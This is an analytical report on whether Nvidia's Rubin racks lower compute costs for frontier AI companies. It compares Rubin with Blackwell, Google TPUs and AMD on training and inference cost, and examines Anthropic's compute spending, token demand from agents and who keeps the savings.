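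A laboratory that buys its cluster has to pay for whole racks, even if the run is short. The example run needs 321 GB200 racks, which cost about $1.25 billion at SemiAnalysis' figure of $3.9 million each. Under Nvidia's claim, the same run would need 81 Rubin racks, which would cost about $740 million at Bernstein's price.

Training in BF16 can eliminate the saving, because Rubin's peak throughput in that format is only 1.6 times GB200's. At equal utilisation, the same training would cost 21% more on Rubin.

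At SemiAnalysis' prices, Rubin has to be 1.51 times as fast as GB300 to break even. In the November MLPerf round it was 1.94 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, which would make that training about 22% cheaper. It was 1.6 times as fast on two smaller language-model tests, which would cost about 5% less on Rubin, and 1.5 times as fast on two others, which would roughly break even. The recommender and reinforcement-learning tests ran only 1.4 times as fast and would cost about 8% more. If Rubin costs 1.7 times as much as GB300, as the Bernstein and Wing prices suggest, only DeepSeek-V3 would still be cheaper to train on it, by about 11%.

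Rubin's peak speed per dollar is close to what the industry's past progress would predict. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, or 2.2 times over the two years between the first large sales of GB200 and Rubin. Epoch's data imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200 GPU. At $55,000, Rubin offers 2.4 times as much peak four-bit arithmetic per dollar as GB200, or 1.9 times as much if its HBM4 costs another $15,000, as Bernstein estimates.

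## What this means for the bills of frontier AI companies

Rubin should lower the cost per token for frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic), but their total bills will probably keep rising. In late 2026, most of the hardware available to them was still older than Rubin, rents for that hardware were rising, and their spending on compute was growing several-fold a year.

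### Why the average cost falls slowly

A company that buys Rubin racks goes on paying for its Blackwell racks, so its average cost depends on how it divides its spending:

average cost ÷ old cost = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* × *g*)

Here *s* is the share of spending that goes to the new hardware, and *g* is how many times cheaper its tokens are. Suppose $100 used to buy 100 units of tokens. If the company moves $20 of that to hardware that is ten times cheaper per token, the old racks produce 80 units and the new ones 200. The company gets 280 units for its $100, and the average cost per token falls to 36% of the old level. If the new tokens are only four times cheaper, the company gets 160 units and the average cost falls to 63%.

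The table gives the average cost as a percentage of the old level. The first column of results uses the 2.5-fold saving from Cognition's test, the second uses the fourfold saving from vLLM's test, and the third uses the saving Nvidia claims.

| Share of spending on Rubin | 2.5x cheaper | 4x cheaper | 10x cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 81% | 58% |
| 20% | 77% | 63% | 36% |
| 50% | 57% | 40% | 18% |

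The new racks' share of spending differs from their share of tokens. In the tenfold example, they account for 20% of spending but produce 71% of the tokens. If they produced only 20% of the tokens, the average cost per token would be 82% of the old level.

The company in this example also still spends $100, but gets 2.8 times as many tokens. If its customers want only the original 100 units, new racks could produce them for $10, but the company has to keep paying for the old racks until it has written them off or the lease ends.

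### How much Rubin was in use by late 2026

Rubin's $20 billion of revenue in the quarter to 25 October would equal about 2,200 to 2,600 racks at analysts' estimated price of $7.8 million to $9.1 million each. This count is rough because some of the revenue may come from smaller servers or networking, and some racks sold may not be running yet. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold the equivalent of 48,000 Blackwell racks by the end of 2025. Sales in Rubin's first quarter were about 5% of that number.

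By spending, Rubin's share was at most about 8%. Buyers had spent around $137 billion on GB200 and GB300 by the end of 2025. Nvidia then reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for Rubin's first quarter, of which about $88 billion came from other products. This estimate leaves out spending in the first half of 2026, which would lower Rubin's share further. The top row of the table is therefore closest to an average buyer's position in late 2026, though it is still optimistic.

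Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those commitments roughly indicate how much Nvidia plans to build, but they aren't a count of Rubin orders.

Rubin's share could grow quickly if it follows Blackwell's path. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell's two racks made up 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the first quarter of 2025, 60% in the second and 79% by the end of the year. Rubin started at a similar level, with 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Older chips also become a smaller share of the total as the market grows. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times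 a year since 2024. At that rate, half of all the computing power ever sold is less than nine months old. A company that buys in step with the market might reach the 20% row in the first half of 2027.

### Who keeps the saving

In Cognition's test, one Rubin GPU did up to 4.8 times as much work as a GB200 GPU. At that rate and SemiAnalysis' ownership costs, the work one Rubin GPU does in an hour would cost $3.57 on Rubin and $8.83 on GB200. The $5.26 saving would not necessarily go to the company that runs the model, because Nvidia can raise its prices, the cloud provider can charge more rent, and the model company's customers can demand cheaper tokens.

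Nvidia's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, stayed close to its recent level when Rubin arrived. It was 74.8% in Rubin's first quarter, compared with 75.0% the quarter before and 73.4% a year earlier. Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The expected drop doesn't necessarily mean buyers are getting a better deal. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, so buyers may pay for the more expensive parts.

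Cloud providers also had pricing power. CoreWeave raised its Blackwell prices sharply during 2026, even though older chips normally get cheaper as their successor approaches. A provider that can raise Blackwell prices has little reason to rent out Rubin at cost.

In an amended stock-market filing on 2 November, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

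Anthropic doesn't give the size of the premium it paid for short-term compute. If it was just 13% over the price of the same capacity under a long contract, it added $567 million to costs, as much as the whole loss. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Hardly any of that $5.0 billion can have been spent on Rubin, because CoreWeave's first Rubin customer cluster started up only in September. The filing therefore describes the market that Rubin was entering. A company that rents Rubin at short notice in that market could lose much of the saving to rental prices, while one with a long contract or its own racks would keep more of it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, and expects to replace short-term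 compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

Customers are getting part of the gain through lower token prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. Over the same period, its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute.

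*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared what it cost to run models on sets of test questions and found that, for the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The paper attributes a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, after using open models to exclude the effects of competition and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Since hardware accounts for the smaller part of the decline, a fall in token prices during 2027 won't be evidence that Nvidia's tenfold claim was right.

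How much of the savings from Rubin a model company passes on to customers depends largely on its competitors. In May, Epoch AI compared Kimi K2.6, an open model priced at $4 per million output tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was priced 7.5 times as high. It guessed that Kimi's price was close to the cost of running it and that OpenAI made a gross margin of about 50%. If Rubin halved the cost of a model sold at a 50% margin, the company could keep its price and raise the margin to 75%. Several companies can run an open model like Kimi and undercut each other, so its price would probably drop.

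Nvidia encourages operators to think about revenue more than savings. *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency* (Gayton, 2026) reports that at a CoreWeave event in September, Buck called tokens "revenue-generating" and presented low latency as a separate economic tier for work in which faster reasoning is worth more. Rubin suits that tier because its largest gains are at high speeds, so some operators will use it to sell a faster service at a higher price and keep their ordinary prices unchanged.

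### Will the total bill fall?

A company's inference bill is its cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the cost per token falls to a quarter and usage grows tenfold, the bill rises to 2.5 times its previous level.

Agents are the main reason usage is growing so fast. An average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, while an agentic coding request has around 25,000 tokens of input, according to data Epoch AI collected. An agent also makes many requests per task. A session that followed the median context lengths in MLPerf Endpoints would grow from 30,000 tokens to 200,000 over 300 responses, ending with about 30 times as many tokens as an average request. Because the agent resends the history at every turn, it would send about 35 million tokens in total. Caching greatly reduces the cost of most of the repeated text but doesn't eliminate it.

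Meta's usage gives an idea of how many tokens large companies could come to use. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now make up most production inference, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026.

Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens, at a fixed model size and price, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it is based on token counts from Google and from the industry as a whole, which mix small models with large ones. Li found in November that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is higher than the May supply estimate but still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

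There is a reasonable case on the other side. Epoch estimated how many output tokens per second all the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could produce with a trillion-parameter model:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

It put potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, mostly by assuming that every software developer who uses AI daily would use as much of it as staff at Apple or Meta do. Blackwell alone could meet that demand with short or medium inputs, but the longest inputs would cause a shortage.

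Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could work more hours than all US knowledge workers. Li and Bye ask whether there is enough work for so many. If there isn't, or if smaller models take over most of the work, Rubin would add capacity that nobody needs, and prices would fall.

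Rental prices are the best evidence of which case was right in 2026. Blackwell rents rose, whereas they would have fallen if supply had been growing faster than demand. This trend could change within a year or two as far more Rubin racks arrive.

Spending has risen with demand so far. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Both companies' growth rates include the period when Blackwell replaced Hopper and made tokens several times cheaper to produce.

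So far, the companies' revenue has grown even faster than their compute bills. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic spent about one and a half times its revenue on compute in 2025, based on the figures in the next part, and a little under 60% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

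Anthropic's bill would be hard to cut even if demand weakened. It has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages about $105 billion a year, over two and a half times the current rate. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use, and many have no long-term contract. If Rubin makes tokens cheaper, Anthropic may get more tokens from these commitments, but it will still owe the money.

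### Training budgets

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports on the company's finances. About 60% of its compute spending therefore went to research and training, where Rubin's measured savings are fairly small.

To see how much this matters, suppose that Anthropic had done all of that work on GB200 and could repeat it on Rubin. (It used other chips as well, so this is only an illustration.)

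| Savings on Rubin | Research and training | Inference | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, as the starting point | $4.1B | $2.7B | $6.8B | |
| Training 16% cheaper, inference 2x cheaper | $3.4B | $1.4B | $4.8B | −30% |
| Training 40% cheaper, inference 2.5x cheaper | $2.5B | $1.1B | $3.5B | −48% |
| Nvidia's claims: training 51% cheaper, inference 10x cheaper | $2.0B | $0.3B | $2.3B | −66% |

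The middle rows use the MLPerf training estimates and Cognition's inference results. Even if all of Nvidia's claims held, the bill would fall by only two-thirds, because training costs would just halve.

The research and training figure covers experiments as well as the final runs that produce released models. The largest training run listed in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size on GB200 in FP8, at 30% utilisation, would take 93 million GPU-hours and cost about $170 million at SemiAnalysis' ownership cost. That is 4% of Anthropic's research and training compute spending for 2025, and even at three times the cost it would be only an eighth. Runs in 2026 may well have been larger, but the gap is wide enough that most of the money probably goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and runs that never become products.

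On every MLPerf training test except DeepSeek-V3, Rubin's speedup over GB300 only roughly matched its price premium. This weakens the case for using Rubin for research, because many experiments use small models. A lab that already has GB300 racks could sensibly keep its small experiments on them and reserve Rubin for large runs and inference.

Companies have used past gains to train larger models. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, repeating the same run would cost about a third less each year, but with five times the compute, each year's run costs about 3.4 times as much as the last. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, larger runs would cancel a 40% saving from Rubin in under four months and the 51% saving in Nvidia's claim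 in five to six months.

In practice, a frontier company therefore gets a larger model for the same money. Someone who trains a model of fixed size, such as a university group or a company that fine-tunes open models for its own use, is more likely to pay less.

### Comparing Rubin with TPUs and AMD

All the savings so far are measured against Blackwell, but frontier companies can also buy other chips. Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all become customers for Google's TPUs, according to Shan and colleagues. In November they published results for the TPUv7, also called Ironwood, on AgentX:

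| Model | TPUv7 ran in | Tokens per dollar on TPUv7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8 | Higher than GB300 in FP8 at every speed, and 1.64x GB300 in four bits over most of the range |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2x to 2.7x Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8 |
| Kimi K3 | Four-bit weights | Competitive with GB300; 1.15x to 2.5x GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | Four-bit weights | Competitive, though Meta designed the model for GPUs |

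The 1.64 figure comes from a comparison with Nvidia's first attempt to respond, so better software could reduce it. Nvidia's chips still won on GLM-5.2 when they used four-bit arithmetic, which reduced quality somewhat.

Dividing Rubin's cost advantage over Blackwell by a TPU's advantage over the same Blackwell system gives Rubin's advantage over the TPU. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, GB300's tokens cost about 1.9 times as much as Rubin's. If that ratio held for Qwen3.5, the TPUv7's tokens would cost only 1.16 times as much as Rubin's. Rubin's saving would shrink from 47% to 14%, and a modest discount from Google could eliminate it. On Kimi K3, where the TPU and GB300 cost roughly the same per token, Rubin would save a buyer nearly as much against the TPU as against GB300. The two ratios come from different models and tests, so a company choosing between the chips would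 need to run its own model on both.

These results use the prices that outside customers pay, but Google itself pays much less. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the older TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 1.9 times as much. Those figures use what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while the GB300 figure includes Nvidia's margin. Rubin would offer 1.4 to 1.8 times as much peak performance per dollar as GB300, based on the prices in the previous section. Google and Amazon can therefore serve their own models cheaply without Rubin, and they have room to cut rental prices if their customers start switching to Rubin.

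TPUs are also available in large numbers. Broadcom, which makes them with Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the TPUs shipped in the second quarter. If the rack estimate above is right, Rubin's first $20 billion of sales will provide the eight-bit computing power of about 1.4 to 1.6 million H100s. Rubin will also compete with newer TPUs, since SemiAnalysis already estimates shipments for two versions of the next generation, TPUv8i and TPUv8t.

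AMD is harder to assess because the November comparison tested its MI355X, which competes with Blackwell, and not its 2026 rack. The MI355X produced fewer tokens per dollar than the TPUv7 on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Those results can't be applied to the 2026 rack, which links many more GPUs and so removes the MI355X's main handicap on very large models. Until comparable measurements of that rack appear, a buyer can use an AMD quote to bargain with Nvidia but can't reliably estimate the rack's cost per token.
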